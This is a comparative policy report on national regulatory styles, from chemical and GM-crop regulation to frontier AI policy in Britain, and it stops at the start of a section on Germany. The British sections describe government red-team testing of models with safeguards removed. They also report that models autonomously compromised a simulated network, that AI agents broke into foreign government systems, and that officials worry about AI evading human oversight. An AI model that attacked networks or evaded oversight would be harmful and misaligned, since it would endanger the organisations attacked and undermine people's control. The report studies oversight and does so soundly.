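# National styles of technology regulation and frontier AI safety policy

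## What a national style of regulation is, and how it could matter for AI

A national style of regulation is a country's lasting way of making and enforcing rules: how formal the rules are, how closely officials work with the companies they supervise, and how much room courts and the public have to intervene. Political scientists and legal scholars developed the idea in the 1980s, mostly by comparing how the United States and Western European countries dealt with pollution, pesticides and dangerous workplaces. They had noticed that rich democracies with the same science and similar industries often wrote very different rules for the same substance. The countries also differed on who could speak as an expert, what evidence settled an argument, and whether inspectors seeking changes at a factory should start with a conversation or a fine.

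Artificial intelligence has revived the question of whether countries have lasting national styles of regulation. Governments are deciding what to require of the companies that build the most capable models, and they have chosen different tools: testing in a state laboratory, a binding statute, official guidance, and compulsory filing before release. If older national habits shape these choices, research on the regulation of chemicals and crops can help predict them. Otherwise, each country's AI policy may depend on more immediate factors, such as whether it has AI companies to protect or has had a recent incident.

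### The same chemicals, different rules

In the 1970s many people expected countries with similar economies and an equal commitment to science to regulate industrial chemicals, pesticides and food additives similarly. As Jasanoff (2013) reconstructs the reasoning in *Epistemic Subsidiarity*, regulators would all rely on the same science and injuries to health would be comparable everywhere, so their standards would be about equally protective. The National Research Council's *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality* (2000) also lists nuclear power, drug regulation and genetically modified organisms among the fields where people thought shared science would override national politics.

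Sheila Jasanoff, who teaches science and technology studies at Harvard, was one of the researchers who found that it did not. *Controlling Chemicals*, which she published with Ronald Brickman and Thomas Ilgen in 1985, compared chemical regulation in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. According to a National Academies summary of the book, American agencies gave cancer-causing substances higher priority than the European governments did, and they built programmes of testing and risk assessment that had no real European equivalent. Looking back on that first wave of research, Jasanoff concludes that the adversarial American process generally led to closer scrutiny of the evidence and in many cases to earlier regulation. She is more cautious about whether the rules were stricter.

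Brickman proposed in *Science and the Politics of Toxic Chemical Regulation* (1984) that American officials relied on science because they could count on little else to make people accept restrictions on chemicals. Acceptance can also come from the authority of the office or from bringing the affected groups into the decision. In the United States, however, Congress wrote detailed statutes and kept amending them, the courts and the White House budget office reviewed the rules, and any unhappy company or campaign group could take its case to each of these in turn. Since no agency had enough authority to settle a question, agencies hired technical specialists, ran large research programmes and documented every rule at length. Their opponents then searched the documents for unproven assumptions.

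European ministries were backed by a cabinet with a parliamentary majority, and the public was more used to deferring to officials. They took technical questions to standing committees of scientists and representatives of the interests concerned, such as France's Higher Council on Public Hygiene or the German committee on hazardous substances in the workplace. Members needed the committee to keep working if they wanted to keep their influence, so they compromised, and they could pass over gaps in the science to do so. A European committee might finish in a few months what took American agencies years. Brickman saw drawbacks in both arrangements. The American one produced more information and made it harder for anyone to gain power by monopolising knowledge, but it exposed the weaknesses of science to the public. The European one contained conflict but left the public unsure how much of a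 decision was science and how much was bargaining. Brickman argued from examples and did not count decisions, so his essay is more useful for explaining how the difference could arise than for measuring its size.

*National Styles of Regulation*, a 1986 book by the Berkeley political scientist David Vogel, compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States. Kagan (1988) reviewed its evidence in *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?* American clean air and water laws set fixed deadlines and penalties of up to $25,000 for each day of excessive emissions. Agencies had to publish draft rules, often hold open hearings, and justify their standards on scientific and economic grounds. Companies and environmental groups then challenged those standards in court. Britain passed short, broadly worded statutes and left the details to inspectors, who dealt with each pollution source separately. The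 Alkali Inspectorate, the main British air pollution agency, set its "presumptive limits" after private talks with companies' technical staff. Prosecution was almost unknown. Vogel interviewed scores of corporate executives in Britain, and none could name a time when an official had required something his firm thought unreasonable.

Vogel did not think the British inspectors were asking too little, because he found no clear evidence that either British or American policies worked better. Both countries had sharply cut the soot and sulphur dioxide in their air, and fish had returned to the Thames and to Lake Erie. American rules were tougher on paper, but agencies could not fully enforce them and granted extensions and exemptions. Long court battles over one substance also kept officials from writing any rules for others. A national style can therefore change how much a country fights over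 its rules without much changing how clean its air gets. Similarly, the country with the longest AI statute will not necessarily have the safest models.

Pollution might have been a special case because it is expensive to cut, but Kagan found the same contrast in other fields, for instance in the criminologist John Braithwaite's work on coal mines. American mine inspectors imposed 140,000 fines in 1980, and the penalty cases occupied thirteen government lawyers full-time. The fines improved safety, but not noticeably more than persuasion had in Britain and France. Kagan later named the American pattern adversarial legalism, meaning policymaking and enforcement through formal rules, lawyers and litigation. Melnick (1986), in *Exceptional Regulation*, pointed out that people thought of the United States as the home of free markets and distrust of government, yet several studies had found its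 regulation more stringent and more combative than Western Europe's.

### What a public will accept as knowledge

Vogel asked how officials and companies deal with each other. Jasanoff later asked how a public comes to believe what the state tells it about a risk. In *Civic Epistemologies*, she defines civic epistemology as the culturally specific ways in which a public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge when making decisions. An agency that meets these expectations can get an unwelcome decision accepted, while one that ignores them loses trust even if its science is good.

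To compare countries, she distinguishes three kinds of "body": the body of knowledge, the expert in person, and the advisory body. Each has to look legitimate, and what makes it look legitimate differs from country to country.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge | Formally grounded ("sound science") | Facts that experience demonstrates (common knowledge) | Knowledge that a group has reasoned out together (public knowledge) |
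| The individual expert | The scientist with the best technical qualifications | The experienced "safe hands" | The authorised representative of an institution |
| The advisory committee | Members with interests of their own, in fair balance | Members who can discern the public good | Representatives of every relevant view |

The American column describes an effort to keep science as far from politics as possible. Opponents test each other's evidence in public, on the theory that the claims that survive don't depend on anyone's point of view, which Jasanoff calls a "view from nowhere". People in the United States take part because they have a stake in the matter. In Britain, much depends on the expert's character and record of public service, and good evidence is evidence that anyone could in principle see for themselves. German committees aim for reasoning that is *nachvollziehbar*, which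 roughly means that another person can retrace it step by step, and they try to include every important perspective. Their members usually have seats because of their position in society, as delegates of a union, a business association or a professional body.

Suppose the American, British and German governments must each decide whether a solvent harms factory workers. The American agency publishes a quantitative risk assessment and expects manufacturers to respond with their own. The British agency asks a committee of respected people, chaired by someone both sides have known for years. The committee will want to see cases of harm. The German ministry convenes a committee of employers, unions and scientists and publishes a standard with its reasons. All three may settle on the same limit, but if the British chair moved to Washington, people there would first ask what she had published and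 who had paid for it.

The pandemic offered a rough check on whether the differences had lasted. Jasanoff (2022), in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, compared the quarrels over masks and vaccines. Americans argued over whether the science was valid, and newspapers framed the conflict as science against politics. French and German protesters attacked the governing party and the extent of the state's emergency powers. In Britain, the damaging scandals were about whether the people who made the rules obeyed them. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, the adviser Dominic Cummings and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, all suffered for breaking or seeming to break them. That fits a country where authority rests on the expert as a person. However, Jasanoff was interpreting events through her own theory, and she chose which quarrels to compare.

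Genetically modified crops are the field's standard example of how countries can regulate the same science very differently. In the early years of biotechnology, American policymakers decided that genetic modification as such created no new risk, so regulators needed to assess only the products. European countries considered the process itself uncertain and wanted precautions for any plant made that way. Under the American approach, the obvious test is to compare modified maize with ordinary maize, and a close match ends the inquiry. For regulators who are wary of the process, a close match doesn't rule out differences that nobody has yet thought to measure. In *Regulatory diversity* (2006), a review of Jasanoff's book *Designs on Nature* for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Erik Millstone describes this split over "substantial equivalence" between a modified food and its conventional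 counterpart. American regulators took a finding of equivalence as enough, while European regulators came to use it only as the starting point of an assessment.

Responses to GM crops also varied within Europe. Austria insisted on its right to decide which technologies it would have. Germans wanted legislation that left no gap in the state's protection. The British government ran a nationwide public consultation called *GM Nation?* in 2003, a departure from its usual practice of consulting people it had already picked. Some of the outcome was accidental. Millstone recalls that biotechnology companies themselves had asked for a review of the EU's 1990 rules, expecting looser ones, and ended up with tighter ones in 2001.

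### The strict side changes

The most serious challenge to the idea of national styles came from Vogel. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) he argued that Europe had replaced the United States as the stricter regulator. His summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*, lists examples. The United States adopted the world's toughest drug approval standards in 1962, was the first country to impose stringent controls on car emissions in 1970, and banned non-essential uses of ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978. From about 1990 the European Union took the lead. It banned hormones in beef, required labels on genetically modified food, set up a carbon market covering more than 11,000 sites and introduced a new regime for chemicals. Vogel gives three causes. European voters became more demanding while American voters became less so; American politics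 polarised over regulation; and American agencies needed more and more proof of harm, while European ones could invoke the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a technology before the science on its dangers is settled.

If the United States was the strict country in 1975 and the lax one in 2005, a lasting American culture cannot explain either. As Vogel puts it, "a variable cannot be explained by a constant". He also came to think that Europe had adopted much of what he had once called the American style.

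Other researchers doubted that there had been a reversal at all. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, objected that Vogel had picked prominent cases, with no way to tell whether they were typical. For their own test, which also appears in the 2011 book *The Reality of Precaution*, they combined scholars' published lists of risks into 2,878 distinct risks, including pesticides, construction accidents and terrorism, and drew 100 at random. For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers judged whose rules were stricter, scoring +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States and 0 for a tie or a case they could not decide.

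*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) compared how strictly the two sides regulated 100 risks and found them equally strict throughout on 33. On another 20, the same side was always stricter, Europe on 11 and the United States on 9. Europe became stricter relative to the United States on 21 risks, and the United States became stricter relative to Europe on 14. The other 12 went back and forth or followed a more complicated path. Only five risks showed a full reversal from a stricter United States to a stricter Europe. The average difference in strictness over all risks and years was close to zero. After 1990 Europe became somewhat stricter relative to the United States, by about as much as if three to six of the 100 risks had switched sides and the rest had not changed. In 2005 the team called this "weakly consistent" with Vogel's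 claim, but by 2013 they were presenting the same sample as evidence against it, although the counts had hardly changed.

Vogel answered that he was interested in important risks caused by business, and that including risks such as terrorism and teenage drinking diluted the sample. Wiener and colleagues then found that at least 80 of their 100 risks came directly or indirectly from business, and that reversals were still only six per cent of those. Their answer on importance is weaker, because their scoring gives minor and major hazards the same weight. They argue that tobacco and fine soot, probably the biggest killers among the cases in the two books, moved towards American strictness. That is a fair point, but it relies on picking cases again. Two further limits matter more here. For 12 of the 33 ties, the researchers found no information about either side's rules. They also scored rules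 as governments announced them, without looking at enforcement, which is where Vogel had found in 1986 that strict American rules weakened.

So the popular picture of cautious Europeans and daring Americans does not hold up. This weakens the idea of a national style less than it might seem to, because a style involves more than strictness. The two books discussed above measured how early and how strictly governments acted. *The History of Precaution* (Morag-Levine, 2014) draws on legal history to argue that the lasting difference is whether officials may act while the science is unsettled, and who can overrule them. American judges have long claimed the last word. In 1976 a federal appeals court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to act on uncertain evidence, but within four years the Supreme Court had moved the other way in a case about benzene in the workplace. European courts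 have tended to leave such judgments to the administration. On Morag-Levine's reading, the 1970s were an exceptional period for the United States, which had lagged before. Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 because the phosphorus destroyed the jaws of the workers who made them. Several other European countries followed, but Congress did not impose a prohibitive tax until 1912.

Her account also has a difficulty. She traces the American insistence on judicial review to the common law, the judge-made legal tradition that the United States inherited from England, but Vogel's quiet, discretionary inspectors worked in Britain, where that tradition began. She has to explain separately why Britain went the other way. Still, her distinction between regulatory style and strictness is useful for AI, because the older research is a fair guide to how a country will regulate but a poor guide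 to how strict it will be.

### The trouble with explaining things by culture

A theory of national styles that predicts procedure rather than strictness predicts fewer outcomes, so it is harder to refute. Jasanoff's framework is especially vulnerable to this problem. One could infer a British preference for demonstrable facts from a government laboratory that tests AI models, then use that preference to explain the laboratory, which would be circular. The only way to avoid this is to base the description of the culture on other technologies and earlier decades, and to write down what it implies before looking at the AI policy.

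Even then, something other than culture may account for the pattern. Kagan opens his review with a Dutch shipping representative who dealt with claims for damaged cargo in Rotterdam and New York. The law was virtually the same in both ports because both countries followed an international convention, but lawyers' bills were far higher in New York and the bargaining was harder. The anecdote fits three explanations equally well. American lawyers and executives may think differently about obligations, the New York shipping business may lack the informal ways of punishing an unreasonable partner that make lawsuits unnecessary, or powerful groups may profit from the litigation and have kept the system that way.

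For technology policy the main rivals to national style are these:

- Economic interests. A country protects the industries it has. Vogel attributed Sweden's early strictness on chemicals partly to its relatively small chemical industry.
- State capacity. Governments cannot regulate without the powers and the staff. After a treaty change of 1986 let EU ministers pass most environmental laws without unanimity, the EU adopted more of them between 1989 and 1991 than in the previous twenty years.
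- Events. Britain dissolved its agriculture ministry and created a Food Standards Agency after the "mad cow" disease crisis.
- Changes of government. Republicans turned against new environmental law in the 1990s, while Sweden, Finland and Austria brought greener governments into the EU in 1995.
- Foreign pressure. Multinational companies adopted European product standards for everything they sold, because the European market was too large to lose.

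Some of these explanations have failed when tested. Jasanoff disputes the usual economic explanation for Europe's position on modified crops, which is that Europe was protecting its farmers. She argues that European governments often firmly supported importing the crops and ran into public resistance. In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) tested five types of explanation against the transatlantic record, including protectionism, legal systems and how serious each risk actually was. They found that none fully accounted for the record, and they put more weight on the circumstances of each risk than on broad national patterns.

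National style is hard to test as an explanation because rival explanations often predict the same policy. Britain would like AI companies to invest there, and it also has an old habit of negotiated oversight. Both favor light rules, so light British rules are weak evidence for either explanation. Better evidence would come from a country whose economic interest and regulatory past favor different rules, or from one where the government changes hands but the way of regulating stays the same.

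### What there is to regulate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the models that qualify keep changing, a law that applies only to them needs a way to identify them. Many lawmakers have used a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, typically 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate this number before training begins, and calculating it doesn't require agreement on what makes a model dangerous. But compute is only a rough indicator of ability, and as training methods improve, models below the threshold can do what once required a model above it.

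A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold. It might test whether the model can break into a computer network, or whether a patient user can talk it into giving instructions it is supposed to refuse. A successful test proves that the model has the ability, but a failed one proves less, since a better tester might have succeeded. Several governments now run their own tests of advanced models and study their risks through AI safety institutes. Britain set up the first in 2023, and some, including Britain's, now have "security" in their name.

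A similar argument to the one over crops arises with AI. Compute thresholds are based on how the developer made a model, while evaluations test what the finished model does. Several countries use both. Civic epistemology ought to show in how a country uses the results: whether a government laboratory's score counts for more than a company's own report, whether outsiders can see either, and who decides that a score is too high.

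The chemical research assumed that countries shared the same science and interpreted it differently. That assumption fits frontier AI badly, because a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, hold the most informative evidence. A government without such a company at home may have little evidence to interpret. In that case, its policy may reflect what its officials can find out more than any national way of reasoning about it.

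### Four questions for each country

This report compares countries on four questions. Do officials frame the risk as a danger in the model itself, in how people use it, or in falling behind other countries? What evidence counts? Whom does the country trust to judge it? Which instrument does the government use: a statute, a standard, a test, a guideline, a licence or a lawsuit?

The older research suggests what to expect from each country. The expectations for the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States deserve the most weight because they come directly from comparisons of how countries regulate chemicals, pollution and crops. The other four rest on thinner and more scattered work. Scholars of Japanese government have long described administrative guidance, in which ministries make informal, legally non-binding requests that companies generally follow. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim found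 in 2009 that South Korean leaders had promoted nuclear power as a means of national development, and the mass protests of 2008 against American beef imports showed that the Korean public can turn abruptly against a decision about risk. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite surveyed Australia's business regulators in the 1980s and found that the agencies much preferred persuasion to prosecution. The expectation for China comes mainly from how the country is generally administered, with agencies licensing first and courts seldom overruling them.

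- United Kingdom: trusted experts test models in cooperation with the companies, with little legislation behind them.
- Germany: detailed law that tries to leave no gap, with the technical content settled in committees where organised interests have seats.
- Japan: guidance that ministries draft together with industry, few penalties, and companies that mostly comply.
- South Korea: a state that promotes AI as national development and tightens the safety rules when the public forces it to.
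- United States: several centres of power making rules at once, open quarrels over the science, and courts that settle them.
- China: central agencies that require filing or approval before release and rely on experts who answer to the state.
- Australia: existing laws and existing regulators, with advice and persuasion first and prosecution rarely.

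## The United Kingdom: government testing without a frontier AI law

Britain runs the best-known government laboratory for testing AI models, but no British statute requires a company to hand over a model. The older research suggested that Britain would rely on trusted experts and little legislation. It was right about the experts but only partly right about the law, because the inspectors Vogel studied in the 1980s had statutes to fall back on.

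### Inspectors, committees and cattle

Parliament passed the first Alkali Act in 1863. From 1874 the law required chemical works to use the "best practicable means" of preventing noxious fumes, and left inspectors to decide what that meant. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 put a similarly broad duty on employers. Parliament took much the same approach to embryo research. After a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984, an Act of 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses clinics and laboratories. British officials have usually had legal powers, though they have often used them informally.

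The scientists who advised them tended to want evidence of observable harm. Without human cases, a toxicologist has to infer the risk to workers from a surrogate, usually rats given high doses. The comparative studies of the 1980s found that British advisers were warier of that inference than American ones. After saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban in 1977, while Britain left the sweetener on sale. As late as 1991 the Committee on Carcinogenicity, which advises British health ministers, declined to recommend routine use of the mathematical models that American agencies used to estimate human cancers from rat tumours. Such caution was sometimes right, as with saccharin, which later research found caused the rats' tumours through a mechanism that does not operate in people.

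It went badly wrong over BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. Government vets identified it in 1986, and ministers asked a small working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, whether it threatened people. Southwood's group reported in 1989 that the risk was remote. It based this largely on scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for two centuries without known harm to people who ate them. The group warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong, but ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government told the Commons that ten people had probably caught a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from infected cattle. More than 170 people in Britain have since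 died of it.

A public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance, driven by fear of causing panic, was a mistake. By then ministers had begun to build a different kind of institution. The Food Standards Agency opened in 2000, took over food safety from the ministry that also represented farmers, and held its board meetings in public. The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, founded the same year, included both critics and supporters of genetically modified crops.

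That commission recommended the national debate that became *GM Nation?* in the summer of 2003. Organisers and local groups held more than 600 meetings, and the public sent in about 37,000 feedback forms. In over half of the forms, respondents said nobody should ever grow modified crops in Britain. Because those at the meetings had chosen to take part, the organisers also ran discussion groups with people who had not come forward. These people were less hostile at first but grew more doubtful as they learned more.

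The government was also running a more traditional inquiry, farm-scale trials that compared wildlife in fields of modified and ordinary crops. In the trials, modified beet and rape left less food for insects and birds, while modified maize left more. In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of the maize with conditions, but Bayer, its maker, dropped it within weeks.

### A laboratory inside government

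Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute without a public debate like *GM Nation?* in November 2023, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is a research organisation within government. Its first chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and it hired researchers from AI companies and universities at salaries unusually high for the civil service.

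By agreement, developers let the institute's staff test a version of a new model before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off so that the testers can measure what the model can do without them. They test whether the model can attack computer networks, could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or might act on its own in ways its operators did not intend. They also try to get past its safeguards through prompting. The developer hears the results and may fix what the testers found. The institute publishes some of its findings and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, but it withholds details that would help an attacker or that the company considers confidential. It does not certify any model as safe.

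The AI Security Institute published its most striking result so far on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without human help. The network was the hardest the institute had built and, unlike earlier ones, contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building it with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

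The test was easier than a real attack would be. The models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the researchers intended. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do to a well-built but unattended network, but poor evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version.

The institute can do little with such a finding. Its staff tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model a few days later, after rating its cyber capability "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework. The institute's results, which it said supported that rating, appeared two weeks after the launch. No British official had the power to delay the release or demand a longer test. The National Cyber Security Centre instead told British organisations to reassess their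 defences.

The institute also cannot require developers to show it their models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which the Commons science committee found that some developers had not given the institute their models for testing before release, despite agreeing to do so at Bletchley. The committee asked the next government to name those developers. Access to the largest American companies has improved since, but it still depends on their consent.

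Even so, foreign governments and companies take the institute's results seriously. Most governments cannot test an unreleased American model themselves, so a British score may be the only one they have that does not come from the seller. The institute can consult colleagues who know about real cyberattacks and have access to secret intelligence. It also has little commercial reason to favor any developer, since Google DeepMind, the only leading laboratory headquartered in London, belongs to an American company. Anyone can inspect and reuse the institute's testing software. Other countries have founded their own institutes, which now meet in an international network. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered these countries the British institute's help.

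The institute's weakness as a regulator probably helps too, because a company has less reason to hide a dangerous ability from testers who cannot fine it. But it also gives the institute a reason to be tactful, since a developer it embarrassed could withhold the next model. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a related danger, inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink in the department and the regulators, and wanted mandatory safety tests, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Nothing in the December result suggests that the institute softened its findings. However, OpenAI had already announced the same rating, so the institute risked little by publishing it.

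In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and threats to the state. That narrowed the range of harms the government's best scientists work on. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes that the government had earlier defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition would cover a biased welfare system as well as a cyberattack. People with complaints about a biased system must now find a regulator themselves. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and found that no single body co-ordinated it. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 and had not appeared by 17 November.

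### The bill that kept receding

The Conservatives had decided against a new AI law. Their white paper of March 2023 set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. The government repeatedly delayed the bill in 2025. When MPs debated AI safety that December, the minister's reply, which Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025) reproduces, began with growth zones and access to computing power.

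In September 2026 the Guardian reported that plans for compulsory testing before release had lapsed. That month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee. Narayan (2026) denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before and said that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

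At the Labour conference a few days later he was blunter. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because, in his view, copyright law already prevented anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, in Britain. A lawyer whom Breese quotes thought he was overstating the law's effect, since copyright owners enforce their rights by suing and a developer can buy a licence. The argument also leaves out the main danger, since the models that worry ministers come from abroad, where British copyright law does not stop developers from training them.

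On 12 October, after OpenAI agents had broken into government systems in other countries, the Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In it, ministers promised to use frontier AI to find flaws in government software, where pilots had already dealt with more than a thousand, and to prepare for major incidents involving AI agents. Most of the legal changes went into the existing Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services such as hospitals and power companies. The government said it would look at how operators could report serious AI incidents and near misses, and at the risk that an AI system might evade human oversight. Narayan told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no power to enforce this.

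Days later the government tabled an amendment that would supply some. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the change, describes a clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could become a critical supplier and fall under the bill if a power company or data centre relied on its model. Smith complained that Parliament would have hardly any time to examine the clause. The government was still promising to pass the bill at the end of November, and ministers were saying little about this part of it.

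The most thorough British case for a frontier AI law came from MPs. Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned the institute and senior officials. The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It praised the institute but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". In the committee's view, goodwill alone cannot ensure that officials see a model before it goes on sale, that they hear about incidents, or that a company acts when they judge its model differently.

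It found ten gaps:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable.
2. The state has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. No independent body has to verify companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release are insufficient.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report incidents.
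7. Nobody can restrict or halt a deployment.
8. Safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, are too weak.
9. People whom AI harms lack adequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack adequate protection.

The seventh gap matters most for the institute's daily work, because a power to stop a release would let the government act on its findings. The committee argued that a separate statutory regulator should hold such powers. Separation has a practical advantage, because companies would show the testers less and bring lawyers to meetings if the testers could also ban a model. A separate regulator could use the institute's findings as evidence while the institute kept its working relations with developers. The drawback is that the institute would have to pass its findings to another body before anyone could act on them. An informal arrangement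 would have to make this quick, since models now go on sale within days of a test. The committee also doubted that one law would be enough, and proposed combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

The formal reply was still outstanding in early December, but Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. He set out four principles: human control, openness about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham suggested that the experts who check developers might work inside their laboratories. Byrne told him that the principles echoed the committee's report. They do,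 but the committee wanted Parliament to enact them, while Burnham was offering them to other governments. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The announcement offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation but did not mention requiring them to accept it.

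Six days later, in a BBC interview, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology from overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, 2026).

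Some evidence supports his worry. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain has no frontier AI law, and the EU has the most detailed one. If the AI Act caused the whole difference between them, which is doubtful, it would account for four releases in a hundred. Reynolds's argument is also hard to reconcile with the October amendment, which would apply to the same foreign companies whenever a British power station used their models.

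### Habit or dependence

Voluntary testing has continued through a change of governing party and three prime ministers. Labour came to office promising to make it compulsory but has so far kept it voluntary, as one would expect if a national habit were at work. But Britain has depended on foreign models for just as long, and ministers give that dependence as their reason. Reynolds defended the absence of a law by pointing to the drawbacks of passing one, and did not argue, as Vogel's inspectors might have, that cooperation gets better results.

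Dependence also better explains the missing statute. An Alkali Inspector who preferred private persuasion to prosecution was using discretion that Parliament had given him, whereas the institute has no such discretion because it has no powers. Judging by the historical record, a typically British law for frontier AI would put a short, general duty on developers and leave the details to an expert inspectorate that seldom went to court. The committee proposed something close to this, so the MPs who want a regulator are following British tradition more closely in this respect than the ministers who are resisting one.

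British habits are easier to recognise in how the government takes advice. Burnham changed his public position after the institute's two directors wrote to him (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). One of them, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. Burnham had also telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the weekend, and he told MPs that the King was convening a session at the palace to follow up discussions at Ditchley Park, a country house that hosts private conferences. This fits well with Jasanoff's account of British expertise, in which people trust experienced individuals with a record of public service. Her account fits the institute's technical staff less well, because they are mostly young specialists whose standing comes from their skill at testing models. They are closer to her description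 of the American expert.

Britain's use of model evaluations as evidence is harder to explain. An evaluation is a surrogate, like a test on rats. A simulated network stands in for real companies, and a model without safeguards stands in for the one customers use. Removing the safeguards is like giving a rat a high dose, since it shows what could happen but not how often it will. A British committee in 1980 would have asked who had been hurt. Yet ministers have put large sums into these tests, including part of the £500 million in the latest Budget for AI testing and cyber defence, and they quote the results abroad.

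An evaluation can be seen as a demonstration, the kind of proof the British have long favoured. The model under test is nearly the same as the one on sale, so nobody has to argue from one species to another, and a break-in either happens or it does not. This reasoning works for the Astra result but not for a reassuring one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network that its successors broke into every time, and de Zoete said that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". Southwood's group was also reassured by a surrogate. The institute is more careful about this than ministers were over BSE. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

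BSE may have made the difference, since after 1996 few British officials could comfortably argue that no human cases meant no danger. A simpler explanation is that Britain did not change its mind about surrogate evidence, but gave AI to officials from a field where such evidence had always been normal, whereas chemicals had gone to toxicologists and factory inspectors. The institute works alongside the security services, and people who defend networks have long hired others to attack those networks as a test. They judge a threat by what an enemy could do, and would think it foolish to wait for victims.

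Ministers still seem to act on legal powers after harm has occurred. The institute had been testing models for almost three years before the October measures, which followed the break-ins abroad. Burnham's statement came the week after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably used AI tools, and he told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The directors' letter reached him that same weekend, so the timing cannot show whether the tests or the attacks persuaded him. He did not promise a law in either case, and Khan (2026) noted the next day in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Labour was still refusing to commit to one.

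## Germany: binding EU law, technical standards and negotiated expertise

The EU AI Act already gives Germany the kind of statute that Byrne's committee wants for Britain. EU officials can demand access to a frontier model, order its developer to reduce a risk, and take the model off the market. Germany was one of 27 governments that negotiated the Act, and at a late stage it tried to keep binding rules for the largest models out of it. The text is therefore weak evidence of what Germany would have done alone.

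### No plant without a law

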